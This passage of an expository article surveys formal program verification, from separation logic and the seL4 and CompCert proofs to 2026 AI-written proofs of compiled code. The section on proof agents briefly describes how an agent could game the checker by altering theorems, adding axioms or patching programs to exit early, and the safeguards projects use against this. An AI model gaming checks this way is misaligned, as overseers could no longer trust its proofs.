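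The argument also assumes that a verifier must reach every answer without help. In Dafny, the programmer supplies the invariants, and in a proof assistant, people or other software supply the proof. Checking a finished proof is decidable. A fully automatic tool can be sound and always stop if it sometimes answers "don't know". KoAT proved termination for about half of its benchmark programs, and no theorem limits that share to less than 100 per cent for a finite collection.

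A third premise, that verifiers have to deal with arbitrary programs, is only partly true. Most programmers have some idea of why their program should work, and they can rewrite code that is hard to prove correct. But even a program as short and natural as the Collatz loop can be too hard to verify, and a malware scanner has to examine programs by strangers, who may have written them to defeat it.

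Cousot concluded in 1990 that the search for invariants could be partly automated but "ultimately requires human interventions". The theorems show only that no fixed algorithm always succeeds. They don't show that a person would succeed where the algorithm fails, or how often an AI system will find the invariant a real program needs.

### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, so their halting problem is decidable. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If a deterministic program receives no further input and has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. Clarke noted that one can test for termination this way "at least theoretically".

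He added the qualification because even a small memory has a huge number of possible states. One kilobyte has 8,192 bits and therefore about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 41 billion digits.

A loop that counts down from 2¹²⁸ − 1 to 0 would take about 10²² years to finish at a billion passes a second. Proving that it terminates takes one line, because the counter is a variant. A proof method that cannot decide every case can therefore succeed where running the program, which would in theory decide every case, is impractical.

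Better algorithms can often avoid visiting the states one by one, for example by using a formula to represent many states at once. But deciding whether programs with n bits of memory halt is PSPACE-complete. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Few complexity theorists expect such an algorithm to exist.

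Checking all the states also gives a result for only one memory size, so a larger machine needs a new check. The usual proof of the division program covers machines of any size, provided no operation overflows.

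## From small programs to operating systems and compilers

Hoare's small language has variables, assignments, conditionals and loops. Operating systems and compilers need much more. A C program can compute a memory address and write to whatever is there, and several threads can change the same data. Both features need new proof rules. Larger programs are also harder to prove correct. The division program needs one loop invariant, whereas the proof of a small operating system kernel took more than 150.

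### Pointers and separation logic

A pointer is a variable whose value is the address of a memory cell. If [p] stands for the cell at address p, the command [p] := 5 stores 5 in that cell. If p and q are the same address, the command also changes [q], which is the same aliasing problem that occurs with arrays.

For two pointers, a programmer can add p ≠ q to the precondition. Ten pointers need 45 such inequalities, and a linked list has a pointer in every cell. The inequalities also cover only the cells that the programmer remembered to mention. Jensen (2014) describes the problem as knowing what data a program leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*.

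John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to deal with this. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, the standard paper of 2002, credits early ideas of Rod Burstall. Reynolds had tried a version in 1999, which the lecture slides *An Introduction to Separation Logic* list as "with flaws". The assertions of the logic describe a piece of memory, and two kinds are new:

- p ↦ v is true of a piece of memory that consists of exactly one cell, at address p, holding the value v.
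- P ∗ Q is true of a piece of memory that one can divide into two parts with no cell in common, so that P is true of one part and Q of the other. The sign ∗ is the separating conjunction.

The assertion p ↦ 1 ∗ q ↦ 2 describes two cells and implies p ≠ q, because the two parts cannot share a cell. For the same reason, no piece of memory satisfies p ↦ 1 ∗ p ↦ 1.

The precondition of a triple must also cover every existing cell that the command reads or writes. Touching any other cell is a fault, and a triple is true only if no run faults. So {p ↦ 1} [p] := 5 {p ↦ 5} is true, but no triple with the precondition p ↦ 1 is true of [q] := 5, because the precondition covers only the cell at p, and q may be a different address.

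This strictness justifies the frame rule:

- From {P} C {Q}
- conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C assigns to no variable that R mentions.

Here is the two-cell case:

1. {p ↦ 1} [p] := 5 {p ↦ 5}, by the rule for writing to a cell.
2. {p ↦ 1 ∗ q ↦ 2} [p] := 5 {p ↦ 5 ∗ q ↦ 2}, by the frame rule, with q ↦ 2 as R.

Line 1 doesn't mention q. Since the command cannot fault when run with only the cell at p, it never touches any other existing cell, so the cell at q keeps its value. The same rule with an ordinary "and" would be unsound. If p and q were equal and the cell held 1, we could "prove" that after [p] := 5 the cell at p holds 5 and the cell at q still holds 1.

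R can just as well describe a million other cells. The lecture slides give the example of a program that reverses the list starting at i and leaves the result at j. The proof describes only that list. If another part of the program keeps a second list at x, one application of the frame rule shows that the second list is unaffected. In Hoare's original logic, the loop invariant would have to mention the second list and state that the lists share no cells. In his later survey, *Separation Logic*, O'Hearn calls the cells that a piece of code accesses its footprint, and says the method scales because proofs mention only the footprint. Structures in which many pointers lead to the same cell, such as graphs, are harder to describe with ∗.

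### Threads that interfere with each other

A thread is a sequence of commands that runs alongside others, and the machine may switch from one thread to another between any two steps. Suppose x starts at 0, one thread runs x := x + 1 and another runs x := x + 2. Each has an easy proof on its own:

- {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}
- {x = 0} x := x + 2 {x = 2}

When both threads run, x ends as 3, provided that each assignment happens in one indivisible step. If we simply combined the two proofs, we would conclude that x ends as both 1 and 2. Both triples are true, but each relies on x = 0 at a moment when the other thread may already have changed x.

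Susan Owicki and David Gries published a repair in 1976. Besides proving each thread separately, one must check that no command of one thread can make false any assertion in the other thread's proof. The proofs above fail this check at once, because x := x + 2 makes x = 0 false. Weaker assertions pass it:

| Thread | Before | Command | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 or x = 2 | x := x + 1 | x = 1 or x = 3 |
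| 2 | x = 0 or x = 1 | x := x + 2 | x = 2 or x = 3 |

There are four checks. For the first, suppose thread 2 is about to run while thread 1's "before" assertion is true. Then x is 0 or 2 by thread 1's assertion and 0 or 1 by thread 2's, so x must be 0. Thread 2 changes x to 2, so thread 1's assertion is still true. The other three checks work the same way. When both threads have finished, both "after" assertions are true, so x must be 3.

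If both threads add 1 to x, assertions about x alone can't prove its final value, because x = 1 doesn't show which thread has run. Owicki and Gries add auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof. Let a and b start at 0, and let thread 1 add 1 to a and thread 2 add 1 to b, each in the same step as it adds 1 to x. Then x = a + b is always true. Only thread 1 changes a, so the proof can assert a = 0 before thread 1's step and a = 1 after it. The same holds for thread 2 and b. When both threads finish, a and b are both 1, so x = 2.

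These proofs depend on which steps are indivisible. A real processor usually carries out x := x + 1 by loading x into a register, adding 1 and storing the result. If both threads load 0 before either stores, x ends as 1 instead of 2. The proof must therefore use the machine's actual steps, which requires more assertions and checks. Two threads of 100 steps each have about 20,000 pairs of an assertion in one thread and a command in the other, and any change to one thread requires new checks against the other.

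Concurrent separation logic avoids most of this work when threads use different memory. If {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} hold, then running C₁ and C₂ together leads from P₁ ∗ P₂ to Q₁ ∗ Q₂, provided that neither thread changes a variable that the other's proof uses. The proof needs no pairwise checks because neither thread can access the other's memory cells.

For data that threads do share, the logic uses resource invariants, an idea from Hoare's work of the early 1970s. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) also use them to hide a module's internal data. Suppose a lock protects a shared cell, with the invariant that the cell holds an even number. A thread that takes the lock gains exclusive access to the cell and may assume that its value is even. It can add 1 twice, since no other thread can observe the odd value in between, but it must restore the invariant before it releases the lock. Each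 thread's proof can then use the invariant without mentioning the other threads' code. Reynolds found a counterexample to an early version of the logic, and Stephen Brookes later proved a corrected version sound.

### Refinement

Local proofs help with code, but someone still has to specify what a whole operating system does, and a specification that described every pointer would be as hard to understand as the code. In refinement, one writes an abstract description of the system, proves that the description has the desired properties, and then proves that the code behaves only as the description allows.

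For example, suppose the description keeps a set of waiting jobs, and its operation "take" removes and returns any one of them. The program keeps the jobs in an array with a counter n, and its "take" returns the nth entry and lowers n by one. We relate their states by requiring that the set contains exactly the first n entries of the array and that those entries are all different. Start with the set {A, B, C} and the array A, B, C with n = 3. The program returns C and sets n to 2. The description also allows "take" to return C, which leaves {A, B}, so the relation still holds. C is still in the array, but it is no longer among the first n entries, so it doesn't affect the relation.

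Forward simulation requires that if a program state s is related to an abstract state σ, and the program can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ related to s′. If this holds for every step and the initial states are related, by induction every run of the program matches a run that the abstract system allows. A program that hangs takes no further steps and so satisfies the condition trivially, so termination needs a separate proof.

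Refinement preserves any property of the abstract system that can be stated as a Hoare triple, but it may not preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows an operation to return any digit from 0 to 9. A program that always returns the last digit of another user's password satisfies this specification, but it leaks a secret that a random choice would not reveal.

### seL4

The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) A fault there can damage anything on the computer. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible and leaves file systems, device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. Researchers in Sydney built a microkernel called seL4 and completed the proof of its C code on 29 July 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues,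 2009) describes the work.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

| Layer | Size | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines in Isabelle | what each kernel operation does |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines in Isabelle, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | the data structures and algorithms |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C, or 15,000 lines in Isabelle | memory layout and optimisations |

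Haskell is a programming language close to mathematical notation. The team used the Haskell version as a prototype, running ordinary programs on it in a hardware simulator before finishing the C code.

The layers differ in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next. In the abstract specification, it picks any ready thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification searches a queue for each priority, from highest to lowest, and the C code does the same with pointers and arrays. The abstract specification permits every choice the C code makes. But it would also permit a scheduler that always picked the idle thread, so anyone who needs to know that a program will get its turn has to look at the executable specification.

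Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They assume a user's program can make arbitrary changes to any memory it is allowed to access, which covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Under the assumptions of the proof, no program can crash the kernel or make it follow a null pointer, and every kernel call terminates.

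Most of the work went into proving invariants. One states that in each doubly linked list, the backward links match the forward links. Another states that if someone holds permission to reply to a thread, that thread is waiting for a reply. Adding a node to a list briefly breaks the list invariant, so the proof must show that the code restores it. The proof must also show that no other kernel operation damages the list. In the step from the abstract to the executable specification, invariants took 80 per cent of the effort, and comparing the two layers took the other 20.

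The whole proof came to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, eight into the first refinement, and nearly three into the second. Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype, took only 2.2 person-years.

Verifying the C code uncovered 144 bugs, in addition to the 16 that student projects and early work on an Intel version had found before verification began in earnest. Many were simple mistakes. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns the hexadecimal value FF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for a null value. None of the bugs found at this stage were in the algorithms, because the first refinement had already dealt with those. That step had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs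 in the algorithms or the design.

### What the team added to seL4 later

In 2009 the theorem stopped at the C code, so one had to trust the compiler, and it didn't show that the specification was secure. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report the cost of the additions:

| Proof | Person-months | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
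| Fast path | 5 | the hand-optimised code for passing messages is correct |
| Integrity | 7.4 | no program changes data without permission |
| Confidentiality | 40.7 | no program learns data without permission through the channels in the model |
| Access rights | 24.4 | the kernel refines a simpler description of which program holds which rights |
| Binary code | about 24 | the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does |

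Integrity took little effort to prove because it can be stated as Hoare triples. The team proved it for the abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the C code. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long. They could not prove confidentiality this way at first, because the abstract specification left choices open in the way that lets secrets leak. The team spent 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months removing those choices and updating the existing proofs.

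An automatic tool checks the binary code by comparing the compiler's output with the meaning that the proof gives to the C code. It checks one compiled kernel at a time and passes most of the reasoning to solvers such as Z3. Nobody has to trust the compiler, GCC, so it can be arbitrarily complicated.

The remaining assumptions stand in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, or a similar number on other processors.
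- So are about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel.
- The processor works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches and address tables correctly.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory directly.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation states that it does not, because programs can also signal to each other through timing.

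The team and its successors have since extended the proofs to other processors. *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022) dates functional correctness to 2018 for 64-bit Intel-type processors and to 2020 for RISC-V, an open processor design. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 News* that the confidentiality proof was complete for 64-bit Arm as well. By July 2026, a version of the kernel for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent tasks share a processor with less urgent ones, had a correctness proof on RISC-V, and the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) lists the Arm proof for that version as still under way. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the proofs cover only kernels that run on a single processor core.

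The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, although people have found faults in code the proofs don't cover. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024, and seL4 also runs in autonomous aircraft and national security systems. At a 2021 hacking conference, a US defence agency invited participants to take over a drone running seL4, but none succeeded.

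### CompCert

A faulty compiler can turn a C program that has been proved correct into incorrect machine code. The seL4 team dealt with this by checking each compiled kernel. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France instead proved a compiler, CompCert, correct once for all the programs it can compile. Leroy's 2009 paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert.

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour. This consists of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading beyond the end of an array. If S is the source program, C the compiled code and B a behaviour, the theorem is:

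- If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error,
- and S has the behaviour B, which is not one of going wrong,
- then C has the behaviour B.

Leroy calls this property semantic preservation. The theorem applies only when S does not go wrong, because S and C may otherwise behave differently. For example, a compiler may remove a division whose result nobody uses, and if that was a division by zero, S goes wrong while C runs normally.

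The theorem does not guarantee that the compiler succeeds, either. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so one has to test whether CompCert accepts useful programs. But CompCert never silently produces wrong code for a correct program. Since the languages in the proof are deterministic, S and C each have exactly one behaviour for given inputs, so C can do nothing that S would not do. The theorem is therefore a refinement result, and anything proved about the observable behaviour of S is also true of C.

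The 2009 version of CompCert compiles a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly code in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own simulation proof, and together these proofs give the theorem for the whole chain. The theorem covers compilation from the syntax tree, the structured form of the program that the parser produces, to the assembly code. In that version, the parser, assembler and linker had no proof.

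One pass, register allocation, shows what such a proof involves. Programs use many variables, but a processor has few registers to hold them, so variables have to share. Consider

```
t := a + b; u := t × 2; return u
```

After the second command nothing reads t again, so t and u can share a register. The simulation relation requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still read its present value. Of these two variables, only t is live before the second command and only u after it. Requiring equality for every variable would fail. With a = 3 and b = 4, t is 7 and u is 14 after the second command, but their shared register holds 14. With the relation restricted to live variables, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

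Leroy's team let unverified code choose the registers and wrote a small checker to confirm that no two variables that are live at the same time share a register. They proved only the checker correct, because checking an answer is often much easier than proving that a method always finds a right one. If the check fails, the compiler stops with an error.

CompCert's 2009 development had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and took about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 per cent of the lines, definitions of the languages 10 per cent and proof the other 76, so there were more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler, a much lower ratio than seL4's. The comparison slightly favours CompCert, because its team wrote the compiler as mathematical functions inside Coq and so had no pointers or changing variables to reason about. Coq then translates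 the functions into a program that people can run. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, has since reported that the proof has 100,000 lines and took six person-years.

On a small set of benchmarks, CompCert's code ran 12 per cent slower than GCC's at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. By early 2011 researchers had also spent about six years of processor time on random tests, and CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong-code errors.

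CompCert now accepts almost all of the 2011 C standard and produces code for Arm, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Version 3.17 appeared in February 2026. The following month, CompCert's developers announced its qualification for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time that using a compiler earned credit towards the certification of critical avionics software. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that such credit lets manufacturers skip, reduce or automate some of the checks that the aviation standard DO-178C requires. The qualification took a large effort and came 17 years after Leroy's paper.

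### Why these proofs succeeded and few others followed

Researchers had tried to verify operating systems long before seL4. In the late 1970s, the UCLA Secure Unix project finished 90 per cent of its specification and 20 per cent of its proofs in five person-years. Its designers had simplified the kernel so much to make the proofs manageable that it ran about ten times slower. Proof assistants had improved greatly by the time of seL4. Its optimised C code passed a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel.

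Better tools alone would not have made it possible to verify a large system. Heiser cites evidence that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. Dividing a system into independent modules should reduce the effort, but a microkernel has few independent parts. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 was small enough to verify because its designers left out almost everything such a system contains.

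They also designed the code to suit the proof. The C programmers avoided "goto", pointers to local variables and calls through function pointers. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it abandons the current operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. The proof therefore needs hardly any of the reasoning about interference that threads require. CompCert's team made a similar choice when they used many intermediate languages with small differences between them, which left less to prove about each pass.

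Proof is also poorly suited to software whose purpose keeps changing. CompCert had stable requirements, since the C language and the processors' instructions change slowly. seL4's specification changed during the project, and Klein and colleagues reported how much work the changes took. One new system call took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another feature, a single-use permission to reply to a message, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took a person-year.

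High cost alone doesn't explain why so few projects followed. In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the total cost of designing, writing and verifying seL4 at $362 per line of code. The usual estimate for software certified to a high security level, without such a proof, was $1,000 per line. (Their 2009 paper gave $10,000, which they later said was a typo.) They also expected that a second team using the same tools could verify a similar kernel in six person-years.

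But most software doesn't go through that kind of certification. Its makers would have compared the work of a proof with that of ordinary development, which for seL4 took about a ninth as much work as the proof. They would also have needed people who could write proofs in Isabelle or Coq, both at the start and after every significant change. Heiser thinks only a highly reusable component like seL4 can justify the effort. Even seL4's maintainers have added features and support for new processors faster than proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* explains that verification still takes longer than development.

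Some of the verification work is becoming automatic. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. seL4 isolates these components, so one can verify each separately, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can do this. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027. The person-years above are all human labour, so they are a poor guide to the resources an AI system needs to write a proof.

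## Proofs of compiled code written by AI systems

People spent years writing the proofs of seL4 and CompCert. In 2026, AI systems began to write much longer proofs, many of them about compiled machine code instead of source programs.

### Why an unreliable prover is enough

A language model can write a convincing proof that is wrong, but the kernel of a proof assistant rejects it, so the model only has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

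The same arrangement works with automatic verifiers. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent writes security software in Ada, and the verifier GNATprove tries to prove that each part meets its specification. If a proof fails, GNATprove returns an error message, often with a counterexample. The method also tests the software against published test answers and against other programs that use the same protocols, to catch faults that the proofs cannot.

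### The working loop

An agent is a language model that can edit files, run tools and act on the results. Given a theorem, it writes a proof and submits it to the proof assistant. If the proof fails, the proof assistant reports the failing step and the unproved goal, and the agent tries again.

Suppose the theorem is about the division program, and the agent guesses the invariant r = x − q. The proof that one pass of the loop preserves this invariant gets stuck at the goal y = 1. The specification doesn't imply this, so the agent can see that its invariant works only for division by 1 and look for a better one. In other cases the goal is true but needs a lemma that the agent hasn't proved yet, or the program has a bug that the agent must fix first.

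*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built around this loop. Aria gives one lemma at a time to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and allows it up to 30 attempts. Earlier systems prescribed how the model should search for a proof, and they proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted. Aria leaves the approach to the agent. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, and all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries. No expert helped with the proofs. However, human proofs of the Iris lemmas are public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

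Shortly before this, Galois' article *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person as its "project manager".

The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem in the file, so an agent could also pass this check by changing the file. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about real-time scheduling, guards against an agent that silently alters the theorem, weakens a definition or adds an unproved axiom. The agent can read the trusted libraries but not change them, and a separate process confirms that nothing outside the proof has changed, apart from imports of those libraries. Aria has similar checks and also blocks Rocq's "Admitted" command, which accepts a lemma without a proof.

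### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source libraries. For each library, developers write one or more small programs, called harnesses, that pass the random bytes to the library's functions.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project with the formal methods company Theorem that replaced the random runs with proofs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how it works:

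1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of the specification by hand.
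3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout, and every response from the operating system that the model allows. In all these cases, the program terminates normally, without a memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The 64 MB limit is a parameter, so one can raise it and repeat the proof.

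The theorem therefore includes termination. The usual summary, that the program "never crashes", omits this, because a program in an endless loop never crashes either. In Hoare logic, this is total correctness with a weak postcondition, which an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy. Some harnesses also check other properties, such as whether compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original, and for those the theorem covers the extra property too.

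The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, including some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The total is roughly 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Claude could not prove every theorem it attempted, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of those it left unproved.

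Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

An agent allowed to patch the code could cheat by making the program exit immediately, since it then can't crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged all patches for audit.

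### What the harness leaves out

A harness usually calls a few of the library's functions in one fixed order, and the theorem covers only those calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads data in pieces. Its read function should never return more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total size. If the data are 64 bytes long, a first request for 40 bytes works, but a second request for 40 starts at byte 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem about it is true even though any program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

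Their remedy is a harness that interprets its input bytes as a sequence of function calls and rejects only the sequences that break the library's rules. A proof that such a harness never fails would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have written such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges. The proofs will be harder, because the sequences can be of any length and each call can depend on the state left by earlier calls.

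Anthropic and Theorem also proved some results with fuller specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. The Lean theorem about zlib that required only a correct round trip did not specify the format. The project also produced an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. A proof can refer only to a written description of that semantics, so tests are still useful for comparing the interpreter with CPython itself. On more than 1.7 million random programs, the two gave the same result 99.95 per cent of the time. OpenNET attributes the differences to known edge cases.

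### Why prove machine code

The trusted base of a checked proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For a proof about a C program, this normally includes the compiler and a formal description of C. The seL4 and CompCert teams removed the compiler, but their methods still need a description of C. A proof that starts from the machine code has neither in its trusted base.

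The division program shows what such a proof looks like. A compiler might turn it into these RISC-V instructions, with x in register a0, y in a1, r in a2 and q in a3:

```
      mv   a2, a0          r := x
      li   a3, 0           q := 0
loop: bltu a2, a1, done    if r < y, go to done
      sub  a2, a2, a1      r := r − y
      addi a3, a3, 1       q := q + 1
      j    loop            go to loop
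done:
```

The while command has become two jumps, so the proof resembles Floyd's flowchart method more than Hoare's rules. The invariant is now a0 = a2 + a1 × a3, attached to the address marked "loop". Checking it requires knowing only what each of the six instructions does to the registers.

Suppose a faulty compiler uses the instruction blt in place of bltu, which differs only in that blt treats numbers from 2⁶³ upwards as negative. With x = 2⁶³ and y = 1, the program would treat r as less than y and stop at once with quotient 0. A proof about the source code would still be valid, but nobody could prove these instructions correct, because the postcondition r < y is false when the program stops. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) considers attackers who exploit such compiler bugs. It looks for patches that leave the meaning of the source code unchanged but could open a security hole when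 compiled by a compiler with a given bug.

Working on machine code also makes the method independent of the source language, so it covers handwritten assembly code, and a processor can be simpler to describe than a programming language. But the proofs are much longer, because the compiled program no longer has the named variables and loops that make source code easier to reason about. A new version of the compiler can also produce different instructions, which need a new proof.

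A proof about a compiled binary removes the need to trust the compiler, but only for that exact binary. Anthropic and Theorem proved their results for RISC-V programs with extra checks compiled in. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, normally without the checks, so a compiler bug could still affect the copies they use.

### A program on x86

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are working on proofs for x86 binaries. Most PCs and servers use x86, which is much more complicated than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published proof of its kind, covering a complete run of a program under Linux, from loading to exit.

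Much of the difficulty came from glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, which runs a lot of code before the program's own. Even a plain C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during this startup as it would on RISC-V with musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. For example, musl's string comparison function has 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the version glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

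The theorem is that every run that reaches main, the function where the programmer's own code starts, ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck before main, although the theorem restricts what it may do until then, such as what it may write to the output. A program that crashed every time it started up, before reaching main, would therefore satisfy the theorem if it kept to those restrictions. Running the program once can show that it is able to reach main, but not that it always will.

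The proof also assumes one processor model and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. Leip calls the release a research preview, and the project had started only in mid-September.

### An operating system with many cores

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The two researchers designed the overall plan and the main abstractions, and Claude Code wrote proofs and intermediate specifications. The result is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

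Verifying xv6 was in some respects harder than verifying seL4, whose verified versions run on a single core with interrupts mostly switched off. xv6 runs on several cores, takes interrupts while the kernel is working and has a file system that must survive power failures. Its designers did not write it with verification in mind. The proof uses separation logic based on Iris to reason about one core, device or function at a time.

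The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can check that xv6 prints by running it. The theorem also doesn't show that one process can't read another's secrets, a property the seL4 team proved separately for its own kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model.

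### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, handles a much richer specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used it to prove security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They claim these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

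The proofs cover the handshake that sets up a conversation and the "ratchet" that keeps changing the keys afterwards. Four properties hold:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that the two parties agree on.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from a contact really does.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the parties' later messages become secret again once they have exchanged fresh keys.

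People guide one agent in writing the specification. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The summary of DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".) The theorems rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a model of 64-bit Arm machine code. A person can read these lines, given enough time, and errors in them would be more serious than errors elsewhere.

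The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the system proved both versions insecure. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failed proof of security, which might only mean that the agents had missed an argument.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary in the theorem is a test program for conversations between two people. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels among the things the proofs don't cover. A side channel is an unintended leak of information, for example through the time a computation takes. The proofs revealed no new flaws in the code they cover.

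The theorems about these four programs differ most in how they treat runs that never finish:

| Program | Property | Machine model | Main assumptions | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz tests | normal exit, with no memory error or failed assertion | RISC-V and Linux, one thread | input under 64 MB, fixed memory budget, no dynamic linking | included |
| x86 program | specified ending for every run that reaches main | 64-bit x86 and Linux, one thread | one processor model, no refusal of memory, no outside interference | only for runs that reach main |
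| xv6 | only permitted output on the screen | RISC-V with eight cores, disk and power failures | the model of shared memory and devices is right | not included |
| Signal | the four security properties | 64-bit Arm | the 26,000 trusted lines are right, no side channels | not needed for the four properties, since a program that sends nothing leaks nothing |

### The change in cost

The best direct comparison is between two proofs of Curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for cryptography. Three people worked for five months on the original proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system produced a new proof in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. The system started from finished specifications of the library's public functions and a trusted collection of arithmetic facts, so that cost doesn't cover some of the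 work a new project would need.

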